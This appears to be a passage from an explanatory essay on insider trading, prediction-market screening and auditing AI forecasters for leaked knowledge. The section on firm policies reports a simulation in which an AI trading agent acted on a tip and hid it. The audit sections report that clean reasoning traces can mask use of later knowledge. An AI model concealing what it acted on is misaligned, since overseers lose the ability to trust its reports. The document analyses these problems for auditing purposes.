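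Some of the evidence was more ambiguous. When *The Wall Street Journal* published an article about one of the investments, Rajaratnam's brother swore in dismay. The prosecutors took this as proof that the brothers saw press coverage as a threat to their inside information. But an analyst who has worked something out honestly also loses an advantage when a newspaper prints it, and might react the same way.

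In May 2011 the jury convicted Rajaratnam on all 14 counts. Jurors do not give reasons, and these jurors also heard from three cooperating witnesses, so nobody can say exactly what persuaded them. Still, communications seem to have mattered much more than the quality of Galleon's research, which the government did not need to discredit. Cohen and colleagues, who are defense lawyers, thought that in many ways the government's biggest win came before the trial, when the judge refused to exclude the recordings. By the time of the wiretaps, the SEC had been investigating for years, had collected more than four million documents, and had questioned Rajaratnam himself. The judge still found that prosecutors needed the wiretaps to uncover the whole conspiracy.

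Even without a recording, the case rested on who had talked to whom. Phone records showed that another trader, Roomy Khan, bought shares in the hotel company Hilton while on the phone with a tipster. After she called Rajaratnam, he bought 400,000 shares in Hilton, a company he had never invested in before, according to the prosecution.

Most analysts use mosaic theory, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from a trader's claim to have used it. The government said it had intercepted a November 2008 message in which Samir Barai, a portfolio manager who later pleaded guilty, assured an alleged co-conspirator that investigators had too few clues to implicate them, since "[w]e all use mosaic theory."

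### Analysis on demand

Galleon needed a staff of professionals to produce research that could justify a trade. Axelrod and Engelmyer describe how a trader with a tip could now do this alone, by asking an AI system about the company, getting a detailed analysis that supports buying, and later presenting that analysis as the reason for the trade. They concede that a trader could have used Google searches for the same purpose ten years ago, but an AI system makes a coherent investment case much easier to produce. They argue that such an analysis might create reasonable doubt under the use standard. It would do little to help the trader under the knowing-possession standard if the government could prove the trader had the tip.

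How much doubt a model's analysis should create about whether the trader relied on a tip depends on what the trader asked. If a model can write a persuasive case for buying nine out of ten listed companies, a trader who relied entirely on a tip can get one about as easily as a trader who relied on research. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the analysis is almost no evidence either way. The analysis would be stronger evidence of research if the trader had asked the model, before the tip, to rank 500 companies as investments and the right one had come first, because a random ranking would put it first only one time in 500. But a trader can repeat the request until the right company comes first, so an investigator would want the record of every attempt.

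An alibi of this kind can also expose the trader who uses it, because AI services often keep the time and wording of each request. If a trader asks on Monday why a company's shares might jump on Thursday, the request contains the part of the tip that nobody could have got from public sources.

A model may make the trades, or at least choose them. The SEC's defense for planned trades allows this up to a point, since the plan can be a computer program that determines amounts, prices and dates. When the SEC adopted the defense in 2000, that suggested a fixed formula. A fund seems to qualify if it switches on a model before anyone there has heard of a merger and never interferes. But if the model can search the fund's files and later finds the draft merger agreement, inside information has reached the plan.

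Manabat argues that financial firms should write specific policies for such systems. The proposals include frequent audits, a visible scratchpad for the model's reasoning, and human approval of every action a model selects. Teams on opposite sides of an information barrier would have separate licenses, so a model working for the traders could not pass on what the merger advisers had told it.

Separate licenses look like the best of these ideas, if they actually separate the data, because they control what reaches the model. A person who approves trades sees a recommendation and plausible reasons, as Galleon's jury did. The scratchpad may not help either. Manabat discusses a simulation in which an AI trading agent acted on a tip and hid it, and observes that the testers knew which stock to watch because they had supplied the tip. An overseer at a real firm would not know which stock to watch.

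### Duties and guilty minds

Insider-trading law was made for people who breach a duty of trust, and a model may not owe anyone such a duty. If an administrator mistakenly gives a model's account access to the wrong folder, the administrator gains nothing, so there may be no breach of the kind *Dirks* requires. The Supreme Court has defined scienter as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It is hard to say whether a model can have such an intent, and fining or imprisoning a model would not mean much.

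A court would therefore look to the people around the model, who may all be innocent. Suppose the model reads the draft agreement and recommends the shares to a manager who has never heard of the deal. The manager lacks a guilty mind, although the trade rests entirely on the draft. Rule 10b5-1 gives firms a defense if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable policies against insider trading. The SEC had in mind a bank whose traders do not know what its merger advisers know. A firm could try to use the same defense when its model had the information and its manager did not, though a judge might well refuse to treat the manager as the person who made the decision.

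The law has a similar gap for break-ins. In a case Manabat recounts, a trial judge found that a hacker named Dorozhko had obtained a company's unreleased earnings and traded on them, but was not liable for insider trading because he owed nobody a duty. An appeals court reinstated the SEC's complaint in 2009, holding that this kind of fraud did not require a breach of duty. Manabat doubts that the SEC would bring such a case over an AI system that hacked on its own initiative. A firm's written policy could close part of the gap, because in *SEC v. Panuwat* the judge treated a company's insider-trading policy as evidence of the duty an employee had breached. A policy on what a model may read could likewise be used as evidence against the people who direct the model.

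The legal answer can be the wrong one for an overseer who wants to know how good a model is. Dirks acted lawfully, but anyone rating him as a forecaster would have to take into account that insiders told him the books were false. The fund manager with the Friday memo might be liable under the awareness standard, even though her research may have been good enough to find the merger without the lawyer's call.

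The idea behind the defense for planned trades applies more easily to AI because it does not depend on anyone's duties or state of mind. If a firm records its model's forecast on Friday and the draft agreement first reaches the shared folder on Sunday, the forecast cannot have come from that copy, though it could still have come from an earlier draft elsewhere.

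## Does a run of surprising successes prove inside information?

Sometimes an overseer has only a list of predictions that came true, with no intercepted call or dated forecast. Prediction markets show how much such a list proves, because thousands of people bet on wars, elections and product launches, and a few of them already know the outcome. On Polymarket, one of the best-known, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of about 25%.

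### Eight wins out of ten

Suppose a bettor buys shares at about 25 cents in ten unrelated events and wins eight times. Assume an insider would win each bet with probability 0.9, since plans change and tips can be wrong. Assume also that a skilled outsider would only match the market, winning each bet with probability 0.25.

Each win is then 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 times as probable for an insider as for an outsider. A loss has a probability of 0.1 for the insider and 0.75 for the outsider, so each loss divides the odds by 7.5. For the whole record, the likelihood ratio is

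3.6⁸ ÷ 7.5² ≈ 28,200 ÷ 56 ≈ 500.

If there is one insider for every 1,000 outsiders, the odds that a bettor with this record is an insider are 500 to 1,000, a probability of about 33%. The bettor is still more likely to be honest because honest bettors are so numerous. Out of a million outsiders, about 390 would win exactly eight of their ten bets by luck, compared with about 190 out of 1,000 insiders.

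Now suppose a skilled outsider could win each bet with probability 0.6 by finding events that the market badly underrates. A win then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and a loss divides them by 4, so the ratio for the same record is 1.5⁸ ÷ 4², or about 1.6. The probability of inside information falls to about 0.2%.

| Outsider's chance of winning each bet | Likelihood ratio | Probability of access, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Probability of access, prior odds 1 to 100 |
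|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 33% | 83% |
| 40% | 18 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

In the last row, the record is slight evidence that the bettor had no inside information, because two losses in ten bets are more typical of a very good forecaster than of an insider who is right nine times out of ten.

Whether the streak proves inside information depends mostly on how well an honest bettor can do. Past records show roughly how well people can do, but the limit for a very capable AI model is unknown, so an overseer could defend any row of the table. A longer record would not settle the matter. With 16 wins out of 20, each ratio is squared, which raises the 500 to about 250,000 but the 1.6 only to about 2.6. Planted items avoid the problem because their content cannot be inferred honestly, so an outsider's chance of getting it right is close to zero.

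As with the merger signals, the multiplication is valid only for independent events, so eight winning bets on the same air strike count as closer to one success than to eight.

### Screening the bettors

Polymarket's international platform records bets on a public blockchain under the addresses of anonymous accounts, called wallets, so anyone can search the bets for suspicious wallets. In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, searched 78,496 long-shot bets by 12,355 wallets. A bet counted as a long shot if the bettor staked at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome with odds of 35% or less, according to Gillison's *Exclusive-More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (2026).

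The group sorted the wallets into 7,761 small fish, 3,278 high-volume "Whales," 760 partly automated "Bots" and 556 "Orcas," its name for the most likely insiders. An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its long shots, according to the group's press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The 152 Orcas active in military markets made about $8 million and, as Gillison reported, won 97.2% of the time on average.

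The definition of an Orca guarantees part of that win rate, because it excludes any wallet that won less than 75% of its bets. A bettor who places two long shots with a 30% chance each will win both 9% of the time, and two bets can cover at most two types of market. Unless a screen requires a minimum number of bets, a beginner who wins twice by luck and then stops betting will fit the profile. The group itself gives luck as a possible explanation.

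More than half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account. They might have joined to exploit a secret, or because a war was in the news. Military markets as a whole provide stronger evidence. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the same group, found that 52% of long shots there won, although the market had given each at most a 35% chance, so some bettors were doing much better than the prices implied. But many of those bets concerned the same few operations, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests, and the percentage cannot show which winners had inside information.

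Academic researchers have cast a wider net. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market, since an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combined five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the trader's own other bets
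- profitability
- timing before the event
- how far the trader concentrated on one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which had a win rate of 69.9% and about $143 million in unusual profit. That win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance, so luck cannot explain the whole group's results. But a skilled analyst also beats chance, and the screen favors winners because profitability is one of its signals. The profit averages about $680 per flagged pair, a small reward for betraying a secret, so many of the pairs are probably innocent. Mitts and Ofir concede that some bets may have been hedges and that they cannot rule out coincidence. They still consider $143 million an underestimate, because the screen leaves out positions below $500 and cannot detect insiders who deliberately bet small.

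The most useful figure for a base rate comes from Gómez-Cram and colleagues' study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarizes. Their test compared each trader's results with what the same trades would have earned if the side of each had been random. They classed about 3% of accounts as "informed" and identified 1,950 as candidates for trading on nonpublic information. That is about one account in 880, close to the prior odds in the example. These accounts are only suspects, and the count includes some honest traders and misses some careful insiders.

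The same research found real skill in only 12% of the most profitable accounts, and about 60% of the lucky accounts later began to lose money, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Waiting for more bets therefore helps to distinguish skill from luck. It helps less in distinguishing skill from inside information, since a good analyst and a well-placed insider can both keep winning.

Automated traders are likely false positives too. A bot that reads news feeds can buy before slower bettors react, so its bets will look unusually well timed. A bot that copies suspected insiders will resemble them even more closely, because it bets on the same side minutes later. Putting bots in a separate category, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective did, removes many of these false positives, but only if the researchers recognize the traders as bots.

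A case from November 2026 shows how a fuller history can weaken a suspicion. The New York Times reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had flagged large, profitable bets on Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan that a trader had placed before favorable polls came out. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, traced the trader's linked wallets and found a long history of large, risky bets, so these bets were not a striking departure. The trader had kept the shares until Election Day instead of selling when the polls moved the price, and had bet on Michigan while one of the pollsters was still conducting interviews. The trader may also have staked $153,000 on Nebraska ten minutes after the poll there came out. Two experts who reviewed the findings thought the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

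### The sergeant and the engineer

In 2026 American prosecutors brought the first two criminal cases over insider trading on prediction markets. Both defendants won a lot of money, but the charges rest mainly on what they could see at work and what they did afterwards.

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant in the special forces, made about $410,000 from bets on the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he had been involved in planning the operation since about December 8 and had signed agreements not to reveal classified information. He opened a Polymarket account around December 26 and staked about $33,000 in about 13 bets, all on "Yes." The bets concerned four closely related questions, such as whether American forces would be in Venezuela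 by January 31, so his record amounts to little more than one good prediction.

Prosecutors allege that he withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault. Three days later, after the press had noticed the bets, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his e-mail. He also switched his account at a cryptocurrency exchange to an e-mail address that was not in his name, which he had created in mid-December, before he placed any bets. An honest bettor might also want to hide his identity once his winnings were in the news, but that would not easily explain why he created the address before betting.

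Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. He argued that the charges were novel and that his trades were not criminal, according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that his lawyer has since argued that the case does not belong in New York, where his trial is due to begin on December 7. None of these arguments requires him to show that he worked out the date of the raid from public sources.

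He was not one of the 152 military Orcas because he built up his position too slowly to fit the profile. The screen therefore missed the only person American prosecutors have charged with betting on a military secret, though its designers never expected it to catch every insider.

The second defendant, Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo, allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished rankings of the year's searches. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality policies, and he allegedly traded shortly after looking at the internal data.

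Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reports Google's statement that the tool was available to all its employees, so access alone would not have singled out Spagnuolo. AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* reports prosecutors' allegation that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the search trends for people, then switched to the singer D4vd after internal data showed D4vd in the lead. Many outsiders might have bet on D4vd, but far fewer would have dropped Lamar for D4vd just after the internal figures changed. The switch is therefore the most telling detail, with a much higher likelihood ratio than the winning bet.

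His winnings were large mainly because he risked about $2.75 million. His return was about 44%, well below the Orcas' average of 132%. In September his lawyers moved to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), citing Wired.

Kalshi, a rival market based in the United States, starts by checking who had access to inside information rather than who won. It compares its users' names with lists of salaried campaign staff, who may not bet on elections, and searches social media and employment records for links between a suspicious bettor and the event. The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). It also plans to ask for employment details before people can trade in certain vulnerable contracts, Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket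 Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*. These checks don't require an estimate of how well an honest bettor could do. They can identify someone who had access to inside information, even if that person lost the bet, but they will miss people who learned it from an insider, such as a brother-in-law.

### Prices that contain a leak

An insider's bet also changes the price everyone else sees. Prediction markets are designed to turn private information into a public price, as *ForesightFlow* (2026) explains, and they do not filter out stolen information.

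On February 28, 2026, six newly created wallets made about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by that day. Mitts and Ofir describe one that began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market put the probability of a strike at 17%. Such purchases tend to push the price up. Suppose insiders move a price from 10% to 30% in an hour, and a forecasting model that checks the market every few minutes raises its estimate to match. If the strike happens, this update improves the model's Brier score from 0.81 to 0.49, even though the model had no other information about Iran and opened no file it shouldn't have.

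Bettors already seem to copy others deliberately. Hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, an Orca bet on American military action, and then a Bot staked $200,000 and a Whale $100,000 on the same outcome, according to Gillison. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that Orcas consistently bet first around major military events, and Whales and Bots followed. It also found that Whales and Bots take most of the overall profits, although Orcas earn higher returns. The order of the bets fits copying, but all three groups may instead have reacted to the same public sign of an attack, with the Orcas reacting fastest.

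Copying the price is legal, and it involves neither illicit access nor leakage if the model has permission to read the price. Alchian may have done much the same with the lithium shares.

Copying makes a track record harder to interpret. A bot that always follows an insider within minutes wins the same bets, though at worse prices, so their wins and losses can't distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is 1). Only the timing can, since the insider has to move before the price does. If a model correctly forecast a strike, an overseer should check the market price at the time it answered. A forecast of 60% shows almost nothing about the model's own reasoning if the market was at 55%, but it would need an explanation other than copying the market if the price was 10%.

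Market prices are often accurate even without a known leak. One day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes and Wall Street analysts 62%, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* A model could outperform the analysts by repeating the market price. It is hard to tell from the prices themselves how much of the market's lead comes from skilled traders and how much from people inside the companies.

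### Whether insiders should be allowed to bet

If insiders make prices more accurate, it is not obvious that regulators should keep them out. In *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that stock market rules do not automatically carry over to prediction markets. Stock markets direct capital to companies and hold people's savings, whereas prediction markets are side bets, with less than $500 million in outstanding contracts. Their only useful product is the price, which informed trading makes more accurate. Macey and Enriques also regard the ban on insider trading in shares as a protection for companies' property in their information, not as a guarantee that all traders know the same things.

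They worry more about people who can bring about the outcome they have bet on, such as a referee who bets on the next call or an executive who bets on which words will come up in an earnings call. They compare such contracts to insurance policies that strangers take out on someone else's life, which Britain banned in 1774 because prosecuting murderers more vigorously would not have removed the temptation to kill. They would likewise keep corruptible contracts off the market, and would leave misuse of secrets to the laws on fraud, ethics and national security and to the rule against misappropriating corporate information, which prosecutors can already use.

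They argue in part that insider trading on prediction markets is rare, citing fewer than 1,000 flagged accounts out of 1.7 million, with about 0.2% of the volume. If the total volume is the $13.76 billion in Gómez-Cram's data, the flagged accounts traded about $28 million, a fifth of the profit that Mitts and Ofir attribute to suspicious bets over a partly different period. The two figures don't contradict each other, because long shots can return several times the stake, but they reflect very different ideas of who counts as suspicious. Nobody has a reliable count of insiders, because winnings alone can't prove that a trader had inside information.

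Mitts and Ofir had set out much of the opposing case in March. They argue that insiders profit at the expense of ordinary bettors who lack the information, which is often stolen from a government or an employer. They want regulators to make clear that soldiers, officials and employees who bet on confidential information are breaching a duty, even when the contract is not a security. They accept that whether better prices are worth these harms depends partly on one's values.

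The case for tolerating insiders is weakest for military secrets, because a more accurate price is most useful to the people about to be attacked. Macey and Enriques would leave the soldier who bets to national-security law. A prosecution may punish the soldier, but it comes too late if the price warned the other side an hour before the raid. An investigation can also take months, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that the money trail often ends at a company holding funds for thousands of customers, where investigators need a subpoena to get names. The group therefore wants an outright ban on the markets most vulnerable to insiders.

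## How do auditors test whether a model had already learned the outcome?

Investigators can rarely examine what a bettor knew before placing a bet, but they can ask an AI model the same question thousands of times, record the probabilities it assigns to words, and sometimes search the text it learned from. Contamination audits use all three methods, mostly to check whether a model in a backtest had already read about the events it was supposed to forecast.

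### Searching the training text

An auditor who has the training text can search it for a document directly. The usual method is to cut the document into overlapping sequences of consecutive words, look up each one in an index of the training text, and count how many appear. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used this method to find documents that were not in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. They used sequences of 13 words or word pieces and kept a document only if fewer than 20% of its sequences appeared in the training text. An earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%.

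The threshold matters because different texts often share phrases. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) found that, on average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in biomedical papers outside a training set appeared somewhere in the set anyway. Matching short sequences therefore produces false alarms, while matching long ones misses paraphrases, a weakness that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes. For example, an article can reveal a merger without sharing any phrase with the press release.

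Auditors can also check a stated cutoff by searching the training text. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo 2's main training text for documents from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, using 14-word passages that no earlier committee document contained. They found 68% of the documents released through 2021 and none released from 2023 on. The latest one they found was from November 2, 2022, a year before the cutoff OLMo 2's developer gives. Models' own statements are no more reliable. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of April 2024 according to the developer and September 2022 according to the model, while the paper's tests pointed to September 2023 and March 2024.

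The main obstacle is access, since the developers of the most capable models keep their training text private.

### Judging from the model's probabilities

An auditor without access to the training text can try membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to judge whether it was trained on a document. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training on a document raises the probabilities of that document's words. The auditor runs the document through the model and checks whether those probabilities are unusually high.

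Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the auditor has to correct for that. The auditor can compare the probabilities with those of a reference model that did not train on the document, or with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. A popular method called Min-K% looks only at the least probable words, because a model that trained on a document should give very low probabilities to few of its words. All of these methods need word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

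The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen document from the training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Membership inference methods can seem to detect training data when they are really detecting a document's age. In 2023, several methods seemed to work well on a benchmark that treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen and articles from after 2023 as unseen. Duan and colleagues then tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, using seen and unseen documents from the same sources and period. Most AUCs were below 0.6. On Wikipedia articles, the best method scored 0.58 against the largest model, but 0.80 when the unseen articles all dated from August 2023 or later, because it was detecting the articles' age. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) independently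 reached the same conclusion about Min-K%, and *CheckMIABench* (2026) recounts that a simple word-counting program could separate the old articles from the new ones without consulting the model.

This is an awkward flaw for anyone auditing forecasts, because the documents an auditor cares about nearly always differ in date.

Later work has improved the methods without making them reliable for single documents. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many reference models, which earlier researchers had thought would take too much compute. Their AUCs were still below 0.7 in practical settings. When Shi and colleagues matched seen and unseen documents for quality, date and vocabulary, the best of 18 methods reached an AUC of 0.68.

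In the most careful experiment so far, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final part of a small OLMo 2 model's basic training. They used the same text in the same order, except for some documents they swapped in. These came from 7,814 pairs of similar documents, with one from each pair chosen at random. The developer's original model, which had seen neither document in each pair, served as the reference model. Even with this ideal reference, the AUC for documents inserted once was only 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the standard comparison caught 3.8% of the seen ones.

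A flag from that test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which would raise a 1% prior probability that the model saw the document to about 4%. With a better score and a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 31.4%, so a flag would raise the same prior to about 24%. When the standard test does not flag a document, the ratio is about 0.97, so an auditor learns almost nothing.

Testing is difficult partly because a model learns about subjects as well as documents. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on other papers from the same archive. That increase was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper.

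Collections are much easier to test than single documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argued that the method works on language models only when auditors pool many documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the model from before this stage of training, the only reference an outside auditor could simply download. Repetition also makes detection easier, and the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. News of a large merger appears in many outlets, so it might be easier to detect than a single paper. But the auditor would still need similar articles, published in the same weeks, that the model had certainly not seen.

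### Order tests

If a benchmark is public, an auditor can check whether the model has memorized the order of its questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for benchmarks whose questions are in arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

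The auditor computes the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and computes it again, many times over. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. A faster version splits the file into blocks, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and tests whether the differences are consistently positive. The order test and membership inference both need the model's probabilities, but only the order test has a guaranteed rate of false alarms, provided the order really is arbitrary.

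Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training text of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their test detected every set that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it was reliable down to about four appearances. It also misses a model that learned from the benchmark's sources or from a paraphrase of the benchmark.

Many published files are not in arbitrary order. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) got a suspicious result (*p* = 0.002) for one model on a set of pathology questions. They got nearly the same result from BLIP-2, an older, non-medical model that they considered very unlikely to have trained on medical questions. The file grouped its questions by the slide they came from, which apparently made its order easier to predict even for models that had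 never seen it. For another model and benchmark, the *p*-value was 0.0005 and BLIP-2 showed no such effect, so contamination is a better explanation there.

A file of forecasting questions sorted by date could cause the same false alarm. Even a sound result would show only that the model had seen the questions. A model that never saw the file may still have learned the answers from the news.

### Hiding names and dates

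Auditors can also remove the details that would let a model connect a document with what it has memorized, and check whether accuracy falls. This test works on closed models because auditors need only the models' answers.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, and simulated trades based on the answers. They then replaced company names and products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test. For headlines from before the model's cutoff, the anonymized versions earned higher returns, even though the names should have helped if the model had memorized what the shares did next. Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge of a company distracts the model. For example, a model trained on text about Google's strong 2019 may classify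 a routine notice of an earnings date as good news. If distraction can outweigh memorization, an auditor who sees no fall in accuracy after removing names cannot rule out leakage.

A drop in accuracy after anonymization does not prove leakage either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o-mini predict credit downgrades from companies' conference calls held after its training cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its predictions still got worse when the researchers hid names and numbers. A plan to lay off 10,000 people means something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology company, and the anonymized text no longer shows which it is. A fairer audit would measure how much anonymization reduces accuracy both before and after the cutoff, and count only the extra drop before the cutoff as possible memory.

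The test also depends on how well the disguise works. Glasserman and Lin's program hid "Microsoft" and "Xbox" in one headline but left the name of the Xbox game *Halo Infinite*. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), Lin, Yin and colleagues report that their model could often recognize the period from undated economic data. But its mistakes in recalling past figures did not carry over into the forecasts, and the system's lead over a simple rule was largest in the months it could not recall, which is good evidence that it was not relying on memory. Careful masking can still work. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a trading test that hid stock symbols and dates, even in the results of the model's own searches, and attempts to identify both succeeded at most 1.5% of the time.

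### Telling a model to forget

An easier method is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only information from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done no better on the older questions than on the newer ones.

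Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' two scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

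Li and colleagues also had the models reason in writing before they answered. More than 98% of the reasoning traces contained no reference to anything after the imposed date, so an auditor who read only the traces would have passed nearly all of them. Yet the gap remained, at 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for models specially trained in reasoning, which had the cleaner traces.

A single answer is hard to judge even with the model's reasoning trace. One model gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, citing how rarely wars end within a year. It may have remembered that there was no ceasefire, but a sensible person who didn't know the outcome could have given the same answer for the same reason. Auditors can detect the leakage only by averaging over many questions.

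A comparison of two models supports the main result. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, the two were about equal. But DeepSeek's extra months of text included both the news leading up to each event and its outcome. The instruction prohibited using either, and the comparison cannot show which one helped.

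The date itself can trigger a model's memory. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gave models the same economic statistics with a real date and with a false one. Every model made lower forecasts with the real date, November 15, 2008. Some of that difference was legitimate, since anyone reading the news that month knew about the financial crisis. But the paper also found that no model could reliably follow the instruction to ignore later information.

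Li and colleagues tested only instructions. Training a model to set later knowledge aside, as the TEMPO project does, may work better.

### Models that stop at a date

The surest way to keep later events out of a model is to train it only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers have built several families of such models, including ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with a new version for the end of each year. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained the strongest so far, which have 4 billion parameters. They used a trillion tokens (words and word pieces) of dated web text and saved a version for every year from 2013 to 2024. They also had to filter the examples that teach the model to follow instructions, since those can mention later events.

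Kelly and colleagues describe the loss of ability as very small, but their results are mixed. On a test of physical common sense, the model scored 78.9%, against 80.0% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size. On difficult school science questions, it scored 35.1% against Gemma 3's 54.9%. Its average over seven tests was 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3 and 48.9% for ChronoGPT.

The model's knowledge can also be out of date. To test a forecast from December 2024 without any risk of leakage, an auditor has to use the version that ends in December 2023, which lacks nearly a year of news that an honest forecaster would have read. The auditor can put some of that news in the prompt, but this model can take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

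The best commercial models are far more capable than any of these, which limits what a clean re-run with a dated model can show. If the dated model reaches the same forecast from the same evidence, honest inference was possible, but if it fails, it may just be a weaker forecaster.

### Asking with nothing but a date

Dated models are more useful as a comparison when an auditor tests directly for memory of an outcome. In a date-only probe, the auditor gives the model a date and asks what happened, with no evidence to reason from. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked a similar question about companies in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, but only about the direction of the outcome. They then checked whether the model forecast more accurately where its recall was stronger, which would suggest that the forecasts depended on memory.

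Arunkumar and colleagues asked seven modern open models and ChronoGPT whether the first official estimate of American economic growth was above or below 2% in each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. In one set of trials, each question went to a version of ChronoGPT whose training data ended the year before, so the data could not include the outcome. In another, a single version answered for every quarter, with a cutoff in 2011, 2015, 2019 or 2024. The AUC here is the chance that a model leans more toward "above" for a randomly chosen strong quarter than for a randomly chosen weak one.

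| Who answered | Could have learned the outcomes? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rule using only earlier growth | No | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, version ending the year before | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT ending in 2011, questions from 2012 on | No | 0.60 |
| ChronoGPT ending in 2024 | Yes, for all but one quarter | 0.64 |
| Seven modern models | Yes | 0.66 to 0.83 |

A model that cannot know the answers can still have an AUC above or below 0.5, because strong quarters come in runs. Suppose growth was above 2% in eight out of ten quarters in one period and four out of ten in another. A model that rates "above" as likelier in the first period than in the second, for whatever reason, has an AUC of 0.71 without knowing any outcome. If it rates "above" as likelier in the second period, its AUC is 0.29. The same problem would arise with mergers, since a model with no information about a deal can still guess that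 two rivals in a shrinking industry are likelier to merge than two companies in unrelated industries.

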